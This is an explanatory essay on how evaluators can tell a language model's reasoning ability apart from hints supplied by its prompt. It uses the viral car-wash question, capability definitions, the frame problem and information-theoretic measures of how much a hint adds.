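# Telling a language model's reasoning ability apart from the information in its prompt

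## Why a better score with a helpful prompt is hard to interpret

Researchers and companies test the reasoning of language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking them questions and counting the correct answers. The score depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt. A model that fails a question will often get it right once the tester adds a line such as "check your assumptions before answering". This improvement is hard to interpret because the model may have been able to reason well all along, or the added line may have supplied part of the reasoning.

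A question that spread across social media in February 2026 illustrates the problem. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a Mastodon post by a user named Kévin, who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is an unstated constraint, a condition the answer must meet even though the question doesn't mention it. The short distance is a cue, a salient detail that suggests the wrong answer.

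Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many AI models, asked 53 of them the car wash question. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field with its reasons. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which Wunderlich wrote for the company, reports that 42 models chose "walk" on a single try. When Opper asked every model ten more times, five chose "drive" every time and 33 never did. The data company Rapidata gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich compares that figure with OpenAI's GPT-5, which chose "drive" in 7 of 10 tries, but the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly and doesn't show how consistently any one person would answer.

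According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took models' failures on the car wash puzzle as proof that AI is not so intelligent, while defenders blamed the people who wrote such a vague question. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, adds that the puzzle no longer works as a test because models have by now learned it from the internet. That may be true of the famous wording, but models still failed similar questions in July 2026. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The average model chose to drive, the right answer, 46% of the time.

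### Prompts, sampling and reasoning

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. The user writes some of it. Another part, the system prompt, is usually written by the company whose product they are using, and most users never see it. Jo came to the car-wash question through one such product, an interview-coaching program. Its system prompt contains a role for the model, a scheme for structuring answers, facts about the user and retrieved documents. The program answered "drive", while every standalone model Jo tried answered "walk", and Jo could not tell which part of the prompt caused the difference.

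Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At zero, it always takes the most likely one. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, reasoning that at zero nearly all the runs of a version would succeed or nearly all would fail.

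The same prompt can lead to opposite answers because of sampling, so one run is weak evidence. Of the 11 models that passed Opper's single try, six failed at least once in the ten repeats. Perplexity's Sonar failed all ten. Its one correct answer had relied on the argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. Even a perfect score over ten runs can be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 74% will get one about one time in twenty.

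In step-by-step reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. The steps can change the answer, since every new token depends on the text already there. A user can ask for these steps in the prompt, but developers train reasoning models to produce them without being asked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and gives a made-up justification for each line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, identifies two of them as poor fits, and answers with the coffee bean.

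### Four explanations of one gain

Suppose a tester writes 100 questions modeled on the car wash question. One reads: "I want my piano tuned. The tuner's workshop is across the street, and a home visit costs extra. Should I have it done at the workshop or book the visit?" Every question offers a convenient option that fails and an inconvenient one that works. A model gets 40 right. The tester then adds the line "Check your assumptions before you answer" to each question, and the model gets 70. The added line is a self-checking prompt, which instructs the model to review or verify its reasoning but does not contain the answer. It could have produced the 30 extra points in at least four ways.

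The added line may have given away part of the answer. It hints that the question has a catch, which makes the convenient option suspicious and leaves only the other one. A model that switches its answer on 30 of the 60 questions it used to miss will score 70 without reasoning about how to move a piano. The hint is supplied information, meaning content that narrows down the right answer and that the model would otherwise have had to work out. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their benchmark, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 everyday requests that each rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. One prefix, which warned that the request might contain an infeasible premise, raised the scores of both models they tested it on. However, every request in the benchmark did contain such a premise, which would not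 be true of a user's ordinary questions.

Wu and colleagues favour a different account, in which the ability is latent, meaning that the model has it but fails to use it. In the piano case, the model would have the information that pianos stay where they are and could draw the conclusion, but the nearby workshop would determine its answer until the added line made it reconsider. For evidence, they went back to answers in which four models had identified the impossible premise but complied with the request anyway, and asked again in several ways. When the new prompt named the problem outright, or dropped the task and asked only about the underlying fact, each model answered more than 90% of these cases correctly.

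The models clearly had the knowledge in those cases, but this was to be expected because they had already mentioned the problem in their original answers. The re-test left out the answers that never raised the problem, which were between 29% and 60% of these four models' original answers. Also, a model that answers correctly when asked whether a slotted spoon can hold water might not check this without being asked.

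Then there is plain extra work. Without the added line the model might answer the piano question in one word; with it, the model writes two paragraphs first, and the length alone might be worth 30 points. In that case "write two paragraphs about the question, then answer" would have done just as well. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much room to work can matter. The team, most of it from the UK's AI Security Institute, raised the number of tokens that six models could use per attempt:

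| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between models and come from two set-ups. In one, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points, which is still large for a change that gave the models no information about the questions.

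Repeating a prompt can improve a model's score even though it adds no information. Most language models read text in one direction, so they process each word without using the words after it. When the prompt appears twice, they can use the whole question to process every word of the second copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that, with reasoning switched off, repetition beat the single prompt in 47 of 70 tests and lost in none, without making the answers longer.

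The evidence that extra computation helps with the car wash question is mixed. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, attributes the failures mostly to small models and to models with "thinking" switched off. Some of Opper's results fit that explanation. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 8 out of 10, and the non-reasoning version scored 0. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 2 and Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right every time. The ordinary Sonar wrote about 200 words on food production in each run and still gave the wrong answer, "walk".

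Finally, the line may have made the model more cautious in general. Suppose the model ignores the content of the questions and picks the bothersome option 40% of the time, which gives it a score of 40. If the instruction to check its assumptions raises that rate to 70%, its score rises to 70, even though it has understood nothing about pianos. Changing "piano" to "guitar" throughout, so that the workshop becomes the better choice, would reveal this. On 100 questions altered in this way, the same model would get 60 right without the line and 30 with it.

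Li and colleagues make this argument about the car wash question. A model could answer "drive" because it registers where the car has to be, or because it treats driving as the safe choice in any such question. When they scored each question together with a nearly identical one that lacked the constraint, most of the benefit of the prompts they tried disappeared. Opper's test had no such paired question, so it can't show whether Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite worked out that the car must come along or merely favors driving.

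These explanations can also be true at the same time. An instruction to list a plan's preconditions makes the answer longer, directs the model to the preconditions, where the problem is, and probably makes the model more likely to object. If the score rises from 40 to 70, that rise alone isn't enough to work out how many of the 30 points came from each effect.

### What depends on the explanation

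Someone who needs a piano tuned doesn't know that the question has a catch, so they have no reason to add a line about assumptions. If the 30 points came from the hint in that line, this person is still using the model that scored 40. If the points came from caution, someone with a guitar now needlessly pays for a home visit. The company behind the assistant could put the line in the system prompt for everyone, but an instruction that works alone may not work alongside others. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a reasoning instruction led a model to answer "drive" in 20 of 20 runs when used alone, but in only 0 to 6 when placed inside a long system prompt like those in real products.

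For the reasons above, a high score under a helpful prompt is weak evidence that a model has an ability, and a low score can also mislead. Wunderlich concludes that for the 33 models that never chose "drive", the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33, but it chose "drive" in 17 of 20 runs when Jo used a system prompt that made it set out the situation and the task first. The wording and format differed a little between the two tests, but a score of zero under one prompt is plainly weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

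The stakes are highest for people who assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. They worry most about a score that is too low, so their work includes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to draw out a model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. An assessor who had stopped much earlier would have underestimated what an attacker with money could do with these models.

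When the aim is to estimate what an attacker could do with a model, a gain from extra computation counts in full, because an attacker can buy computation too. A latent ability that a simple instruction can trigger also counts in full. A gain from information supplied in the prompt is harder to judge. If an expert who knows the solution writes a hint and the model then succeeds, the result is some evidence of what the model can do for an expert, but rather little evidence of what it would do for a novice who could not have written the hint.

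## Deciding which ability is being claimed

Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "My phone won't turn on. The repair shop is half an hour's walk away. Should I ring to ask whether they're open, or just walk over?" The model recommends ringing in nine runs out of ten, even though the user's phone is dead. A tester then adds the line "Check that the plan is possible", and the model recommends walking in nine runs out of ten.

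Whether this model can spot an impossible plan depends on which of three claims the tester is making. The unprompted claim is that the model accounts for the dead phone when a user asks the plain question, which is false here. The prompted claim is that it does so when the prompt tells it to check, and the results support this, at least for one question. The best-case claim is that it could do so under the best possible elicitation, and success under one simple instruction supports this too.

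A company whose customers type plain questions needs the unprompted claim. If the company puts the checking line in its system prompt, it needs the prompted claim for that exact system prompt and its customers' usual questions, most of which have no catch. People who assess whether a model could help an attacker need the best-case claim, because an attacker can keep rewriting the prompt until something works. Anyone who wants to argue that models lack an ability also needs the best-case claim, because a model that fails under one prompt might succeed under another.

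What "unprompted" means also depends on what the tester counts as the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They treat the system prompt, the sampling settings and any tools as background conditions, but add that a feature can sensibly count as part of the model if every evaluation keeps it fixed. A company with the checking line in its system prompt could therefore truthfully advertise that its product notices dead phones unprompted, even though the same claim about the underlying model would be false.

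### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics a distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language. The psychologist Firestone (2020) uses these examples in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to argue that a machine, like a person, can fail either because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't show it.

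Psychologists find out which it is by testing for the ability in a way that avoids the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry about where they will land, which could mean that they don't expect things to fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. The method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but their vocal tract may be the only obstacle, so one project raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

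In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle without supplying any of the ability they were testing. Whether "Check that the plan is possible" does the same for the phone question depends on the ability being tested, so the distinction between competence and performance doesn't help until the tester has named that ability. If the tester wants to find out whether the model knows that dead phones can't make calls, the line resembles the puppet show, because it contains nothing about phones. If the ability is noticing that a plan can't work, the line supplies part of it by telling the model to look for a problem, as if the experimenter had told the infants to watch for anything that ought to fall.

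Testers can overestimate or underestimate a model's competence. They can overestimate it by being anthropomorphic and reading human understanding into a fluent answer. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) addresses the opposite bias, which leads people to deny models abilities they have. One form of it, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking an incidental factor that makes a competent model fail. For instance, if the tester had demanded a one-word answer to the phone question, the format might have caused the failure. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research by Hu and Frank in which such demands hid what models could do.

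The other form is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people don't solve it that way. It is fair to warn against this, but the warning shouldn't excuse every odd method. Suppose the model recommends walking because it has picked up a statistical link between broken phones and visits to shops. This method will probably fail for a user whose internet connection is down and who asks whether to email the provider. If it worked there and everywhere else, its oddness would be no reason to deny that the model has the ability.

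### Succeeding when it tries

A model can reliably succeed at a task under some conditions without having the ability being tested. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question is will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 every time without doing any addition. According to Harding and Sharadin, many people who test models assume that reliable success under some set of conditions is enough to show an ability.

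Harding and Sharadin base their definition on an old idea about human ability, that being able to do something means that you would succeed if you tried. In their sense, a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They don't assume that the model has intentions. A model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many questions when it tries.

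They propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the tester changes a detail that matters to the task, and stay the same when the detail doesn't matter. For the sum, replacing 23 with 24 should change the output, but replacing the plus sign with "plus" should not. In the phone question, replacing "phone" with "tablet" should change the output because it makes the call possible again, but replacing "half an hour" with "thirty minutes" should not.

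Suppose that, with the checking line, the model recommends walking for the phone and ringing for the tablet, and rewording makes no difference. If it does this across many such questions, it has the ability on Harding and Sharadin's account, even if it does badly without the line. Its earlier advice to ring may have had another aim, such as saving the user a wasted trip. If it recommends walking for the tablet too, its answers don't count as attempts to check the plan, and the tester discards them. The more answers the tester has to discard, the weaker the evidence for the ability.

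This account suits the best-case claim, but it doesn't establish the unprompted one. Harding and Sharadin suggest that testers who care about what a model will do in practice should also report how likely it is to try. They also distinguish prompts that can get a model to try the right task, such as solved examples, from prompts that make an attempt more likely to succeed, such as an instruction to reason step by step. "Check that the plan is possible" seems to get the model to try, but it probably also makes the answer longer, so it may raise the chance of success too.

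A model can pass the behavioural test even when a helpful prompt has made the whole inference for it. Harding and Sharadin want to exclude prompts that let a model succeed by repeating what the user told it, and they rely on the condition that the model is trying to do the task. But suppose a prompt includes the rule "a phone that won't turn on can't make calls, but a dead tablet doesn't stop you ringing". The model would answer "walk" when the phone is dead and "ring" when the tablet is, however the questions were worded, and so would pass. To detect this, the tester needs questions that the rule doesn't cover, such as the one about emailing the internet provider. This remedy also follows from Harding and Sharadin's general advice to look for changes under which two explanations predict different answers.

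Other definitions give a different verdict on the same model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance over a range of questions *q* and a range of prompts *p*:

E[*m*(*q*, *p*)] ≥ τ

Here *m* is the score on one question with one prompt, E is the average over both ranges, and τ is a threshold. The performance must also hold up under small changes of wording. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with each of 19 plain prompts, and 90% of the time with a 20th prompt that includes the checking line. The average is 14%, so with a threshold of 50% the capability is not present by this definition. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one good set of conditions is enough. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability like this latent, meaning that prompting or a direct change to the model's internal activity can bring it out. It calls a capability absent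 if the model would need training to acquire it.

Repeated sampling also makes best-case claims vulnerable to luck. A model that picks at random between ringing and walking has a 99.9% chance of recommending walking at least once in ten tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of success on each question, with one threshold close to zero and a higher one for reliable success. A model that succeeds only occasionally falls between the two and doesn't count as capable.

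A single failure is equally weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls one failed question "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because chance, ambiguous wording or an error in reading off the answer may have caused the failure. It looks for a stable pattern over groups of similar questions. To make a claim about whether a model notices dead phones, a tester therefore needs many questions about plans that can't work, with different objects and obstacles.

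A tester can also report several scores without deciding which one measures the "real" ability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures performance on a task with nothing supplied, with correct answers to its prerequisite tasks, and with wrong answers to them. For the phone question, the supplied answer could be that this phone can't make calls, or falsely that it can. A model that succeeds only when given the correct fact can draw the final conclusion but has not shown that it would find the fact on its own.

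### Finding a task or teaching it

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored higher as testers put more solved examples into the prompt, and many people concluded that the model was learning from the examples. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argues that the examples mostly indicate which of its already learned tasks the model should perform. If so, a prompt that makes the task clear should work just as well without examples.

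One test of this used translation from French to English, scored in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. On the larger of two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A bare prompt, which gave the French sentence after the label "French:" and then the label "English:", scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuous text. On the smaller version, the bare prompt scored 23.5 with no examples, slightly below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format scored with ten. This is only one task, but it suits the question because ten sentences are too few to learn French from.

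In many of its worst results, GPT-3 had written another French sentence, or a row of blanks for someone to fill in, instead of a translation. Reynolds and McDonell recommend that testers report scores both with and without such cases, so that readers can tell a failed attempt from no attempt. Harding and Sharadin drew a similar distinction three years later.

On Reynolds and McDonell's view, "Check that the plan is possible" points the model to a task it has already learned, checking plans, without teaching it anything about phones. That is probably how the line works. A clearer prompt makes a translation test fairer, because someone who wants a translation knows that they want one and can name the task themselves. But the user with the dead phone doesn't know that the plan needs checking, so working that out is much of what they needed the model to do.

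### What it means to infer an unstated constraint

Researchers faced the problem of unstated conditions long before language models existed. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. In one example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then makes a call. The proof needs the assumption that the person still has a telephone after looking up the number. Nobody would think to mention this, but the proof fails without it. The frame problem is that, with *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, a programmer might have to write down *m* × *n* such assumptions, or 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 facts.

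*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates this technical problem from the broader one that philosophers took up, which is how anyone who reasons can pick out what is relevant without first going through everything that isn't. In a 1984 essay, *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out. It has the information that the bomb is on the wagon but fails to conclude that the bomb will come out too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. This robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls and is starting a proof about the turning of the wheels when the bomb goes off.

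A model that tells the user to call from a dead phone makes the same mistake as the robot with the wagon. The fact it needs is in the question, but it doesn't use it. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) returns to McCarthy and Hayes's division of AI into an epistemological part, about which facts a program needs and how to represent them, and a heuristic part, about how to use those facts to solve a problem. The failure on the phone question looks heuristic because the model was given the fact, and for the same reason the ability looks latent.

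McCarthy's qualification problem is that nobody can state or check all the conditions an action needs in order to succeed, because the list of things that could go wrong has no end. In a puzzle he discussed in a 1980 paper, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined someone who proposes using a bridge instead, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When this person hears the proper solution, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars. If the puzzle is changed to rule out those problems, they can object that there might be a sea monster.

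McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a rule for jumping to conclusions. Roughly, the program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. This rules out the sea monster but not the dead phone, which follows from what the user wrote and common knowledge about phones. Inferring an unstated constraint therefore means finding a condition that follows from the request and ordinary knowledge and that changes the answer. Listing conditions is not enough, because a model that warned every user about leaks and sea monsters would mention many true conditions and be useless.

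In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, by being truthful, relevant and no wordier than necessary. People can leave much unsaid because listeners use this assumption to fill in the rest. In one of his examples, a driver says that they have run out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the reply would be pointless if they thought it was closed. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way a conversational implicature.

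The requirement that the car be at the car wash is background that a cooperative speaker has no reason to spell out. It isn't quite an implicature, because the person who asks whether to walk isn't trying to convey it. Grice's account also gives some support to the wrong answer. Someone who asks whether to ring or walk implies that both are possible, so a charitable listener could conclude that there is a second phone in the house. A model that recommends ringing may have read the question this way, or it may have missed the problem. A test that accepts only "ring" or "walk" can't distinguish the two, whereas a free-text answer such as "ring from another phone if you have one" would show that the model had noticed the problem.

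Since unstated conditions are endless, someone has to decide which ones a model should infer. McCarthy's boat example shows that logic can't settle this. The person asking a question could, but nobody is actually asking a benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues left the decision to human raters and kept a question only if at least four out of five agreed on what to do. They also excluded questions where either action was acceptable, and some medical questions where people could dispute the constraint.

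Agreement among raters is a reasonable standard for everyday advice, where the aim is to give users what they would expect from a sensible person. But it makes "correct" mean "what most people would do", and most people miss things that a pharmacist or an electrician would notice. For medical, legal or technical advice, experts should decide what is correct, and they should count less likely conditions when the harm would be severe. An assistant can ignore the chance that the repair shop has burned down, but when someone asks how to take two medicines, even an unlikely interaction may be worth checking.

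### Five criteria for having inferred it

Once the tester knows which condition the model should infer, they need a standard for judging whether it did. There are five possible criteria, and a model can meet some but not others.

| Criterion | In the phone question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer fits the constraint | The model recommends walking | It may recommend walking whatever the question is |
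| The answer changes when the constraint goes | It recommends ringing when only the tablet is dead | It may rely on a narrow link between words |
| The reasoning mentions the constraint | It writes that the phone can't make calls | The answer may not depend on what it wrote |
| The model represents the constraint internally | Its internal activity carries the information that calling is impossible | It may not use that information |
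| The representation drives the answer | Changing that activity changes the recommendation | The long walk may still outweigh it in other cases |

An answer that fits the constraint is enough to show the ability if no simple policy could have produced it. This is often true of dangerous abilities. A model that writes a working program for breaking into a computer has met many unstated conditions, which it couldn't have done just by being cautious. It also doesn't matter to an attacker whether the model would have handled a harmless version of the task equally well. When there are only two options, though, a model can get a perfect score by always choosing the same one, so fitting answers are weak evidence.

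For claims about everyday advice, prompted or unprompted, the answer should also change when the constraint is removed. Li and colleagues therefore call a model selective if it prefers driving in their original car wash question and walking in an altered version, where the user only wants to buy a gift card there. They limit their claims to behaviour. When they write that a model was right for the wrong reason, they mean only that it answered the original question correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

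If two questions differ in a single word and the model's answers reliably differ, something in the model must carry that difference through to the answer. It could be a learned link between broken phones and shops rather than anything like "this phone can't make calls". One pair of questions is therefore not enough, and the pairs should cover many kinds of obstacle. If a model answers correctly about dead phones, missing internet connections and lost car keys, and also about the same situations without the problem, it is unlikely to be relying on a separate link for each.

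Reasoning that mentions the constraint is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Wu and colleagues found answers in which models identified an impossible premise and then complied with the request anyway. A model can also give the right one-word answer without writing any reasoning. Reynolds and McDonell argue that anything a model writes after its verdict can only rationalise it. For a single answer, this follows from how models produce text, since later words can't change earlier ones. Mentioning the constraint still helps the user, because someone who reads "your phone can't make calls" can reply that they have a landline.

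A model's internal representations matter most for claims about what it knows. If a researcher can read from the model's internal activity that a phone call is impossible, but the model still recommends making it, this is good evidence that the model has the information and doesn't use it. It doesn't by itself support the claim that the model inferred the constraint in any sense that would help a user.

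To claim that a model used the constraint to reach its answer, a tester has to intervene on the model's internal activity and show that the representation drives the answer. Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test can't separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that testers may have to look inside the model. Looking inside is worth the effort for explaining a model's answers or predicting its behaviour in situations unlike any in the test. A company choosing a system prompt doesn't need to do this, but it does need to test the model, with that prompt in place, on varied pairs of questions that resemble what its customers ask.

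### Does a hint remove the test?

One objection to giving prompted scores any weight here is that they measure a different and less interesting ability. The frame problem suggests that the hard part of everyday reasoning is noticing which of countless facts matter. On this view, if the model is told to check whether the plan is possible, it no longer has to notice that this matters, and the rest is easy.

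The objection is right about the unprompted claim. A score of 90% with the checking line is no evidence that the model would notice the dead phone by itself. But to notice it, the model has to both doubt the plan and find what is wrong with it. Given "Check that the plan is possible", the model doesn't have to raise the doubt itself, but it must still identify the dead phone as the problem, rather than the weather, the shop's opening hours or the length of the walk. "Remember that the phone is dead" would leave it almost nothing to work out. A prompted test can therefore still measure part of the model's ability to find the problem, but it measures less of it as the hint becomes more specific.

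A model that needs a reminder may still have the ability, so the objection also goes too far if it implies otherwise. In Rapidata's survey, more than a quarter of the people chose to walk to the car wash. They could probably work out that a car has to be there to get washed, but answered without thinking.

However, that judgement rests on a lot of other evidence about people, who do take their cars with them when they go to wash them. For a model, such evidence has to come from further tests. Suppose a model notices obstacles in 10% of plain questions and 90% of those with a checking line, and stays selective in both conditions. Harding and Sharadin would credit it with the ability, and a defender of the objection would not. They would agree on both numbers, and the 10% is the one that matters to a user who doesn't know that the plan needs checking.

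## Working out what an instruction gives the model

A prompt that raises a model's score from 10% to 90% may contain anything from a single extra word to the answer itself, so the tester has to read the prompt as closely as the answers and list everything in it that could have helped. For example, a user might ask, "I need a new passport photo. My brother is going into town this afternoon and has offered to run errands for me. Should I ask him to get it done, or go myself tomorrow?" The user has to go because the photo must be of them, but the brother's offer suggests the wrong answer.

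### What a prompt can add

The table lists six additions to the passport question, roughly in order of how much of the solution each one contains.

| What the prompt adds | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger word | "Wait." | Doubt the plan, find the problem and choose |
| A general procedure | "State the goal, then list what it requires." | Work out that the goal requires the user's presence |
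| A missing task requirement | "If a plan can't work, say so." | Find out whether the plan can work |
| A warning | "The user may have overlooked something." | Find what the user overlooked |
| A hint specific to the question | "Who will be in the picture?" | Draw the conclusion |
| The answer | "The user has to go in person." | Repeat it |

A trigger word contains nothing about passports, but it can still suggest that the model's answer was wrong, as "Wait" does when the tester adds it after the model has answered.

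A general procedure can be treated as revealing less than a hint, mainly because someone who has never seen the test questions can write one. However, some procedures fit a particular test more closely than others. "Work step by step" suits any question, while "List who and what has to be physically present" suits questions about car washes, pianos and passport photos, and few others. If a tester writes the second instruction after reading the questions, it contains part of the solution even though it looks general.

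A task requirement specifies what counts as a good answer. If the prompt leaves it out, the model may notice that the brother can't sit for the photo and still compare the two trips for convenience, because the user asked it to choose between them. In that case, its failure to object isn't evidence that it couldn't find the problem.

A warning nearly gives away the answer to a two-option question like the one about the piano, but a model warned about one bad clause in a long contract still has to find the clause, which is most of the task.

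Real instructions usually combine several of these. For instance, "Check your assumptions before you answer" is both a procedure and a warning. It is best to match each phrase of an instruction to a row of the table.

### Measuring the gain in bits

A tester can put a number on how much a hint helps by comparing the probability of the right answer with and without it:

gain = log₂ *p*(answer | question, hint) − log₂ *p*(answer | question)

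Suppose a model answers the passport question correctly 10% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The gain is log₂ 0.80 − log₂ 0.10 = log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Each bit doubles the probability, from 10% to 20%, to 40%, to 80%. A hint that halves the probability has a gain of −1 bit. A model that already succeeds 80% of the time can't gain more than about 0.32 bits, so a small gain may just mean that the model had little room to improve.

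The formula gives an infinite gain if the model never succeeds without the hint. More runs help, since a model with a true success rate of 14% will still fail 20 times in a row about one time in twenty. Another solution is to read the probabilities directly. In part of *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues placed the word "Final:" after the car wash question and compared the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word. Six of the seven models preferred walking, with average odds between about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. A hint that raised the probability of "DRIVE" to 80% would be worth 3 bits to the least confident of these six and nearly 20 bits to the most confident. This method measures only an immediate answer, because when a model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on what it happened to write.

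The theory behind such measures comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Standard information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an encrypted message reveals as much about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because they could always break the code. A real reader learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set *V* of predictive models that the observer is able to use:

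I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | ∅) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

H_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average surprise that any model in *V* can achieve when it predicts *Y* from *X*, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual value of *Y*. The symbol ∅ means no input. By this definition, decrypting a message creates usable information, although it adds none in Shannon's sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also defines a conditional version, which is the usable information that one input adds to another. For a prompt, that would be what the hint adds to the question.

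*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) adapts the measure to single examples. Its score is the log-probability of the right label given the input, minus its log-probability given no input. The gain has the same form, except that the baseline is the plain question instead of no input. The two aren't quite the same, because Ethayarajh and colleagues train one copy of the model with the inputs and another without them, whereas a tester who adds a hint leaves the model unchanged.

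Since the measure depends on the model, it can't distinguish a hint that teaches the model something from one that prompts it to use what it already knows. The passport question already determines its answer, so a perfect reasoner would get it right every time and would gain zero bits from any addition, even the answer itself. Every bit that a real model gains reflects some limit on how it uses the question. Suppose the hint "the person in the photo has to be at the studio" takes two models from 10% to 80%. Both gain 3 bits, even if one already knew this but didn't apply it and the other learned it from the hint. As with the rule about dead phones, the tester needs questions that the hint doesn't cover, such as whether the brother could get the user's hair cut.

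The measure is better at finding leaks. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that just 50 potentially offensive words in a popular hate-speech dataset contained most of the information that the model BERT could use to predict the labels. A tester can isolate part of a prompt in the same way, by deleting the question and keeping only the warning and the two options. If the model then picks "go myself tomorrow" 50% of the time without the warning and 75% of the time with it, the warning is worth 0.6 bits to a model that doesn't have the question, and that part of the gain can't come from reasoning about passport photos.

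### Two other ways to price help

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the value of a prompt in training examples. They trained two versions of RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, to classify texts. One version had a generic classifier attached and learned from the texts and labels alone. The other received each text inside a prompt, such as a passage and a question followed by a blank to fill with "yes" or "no". They trained both on growing numbers of examples, starting with ten, and compared how many each needed to reach the same accuracy.

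On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it was worth about 750. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it was worth −424, meaning the prompted version needed more examples than the unprompted one.

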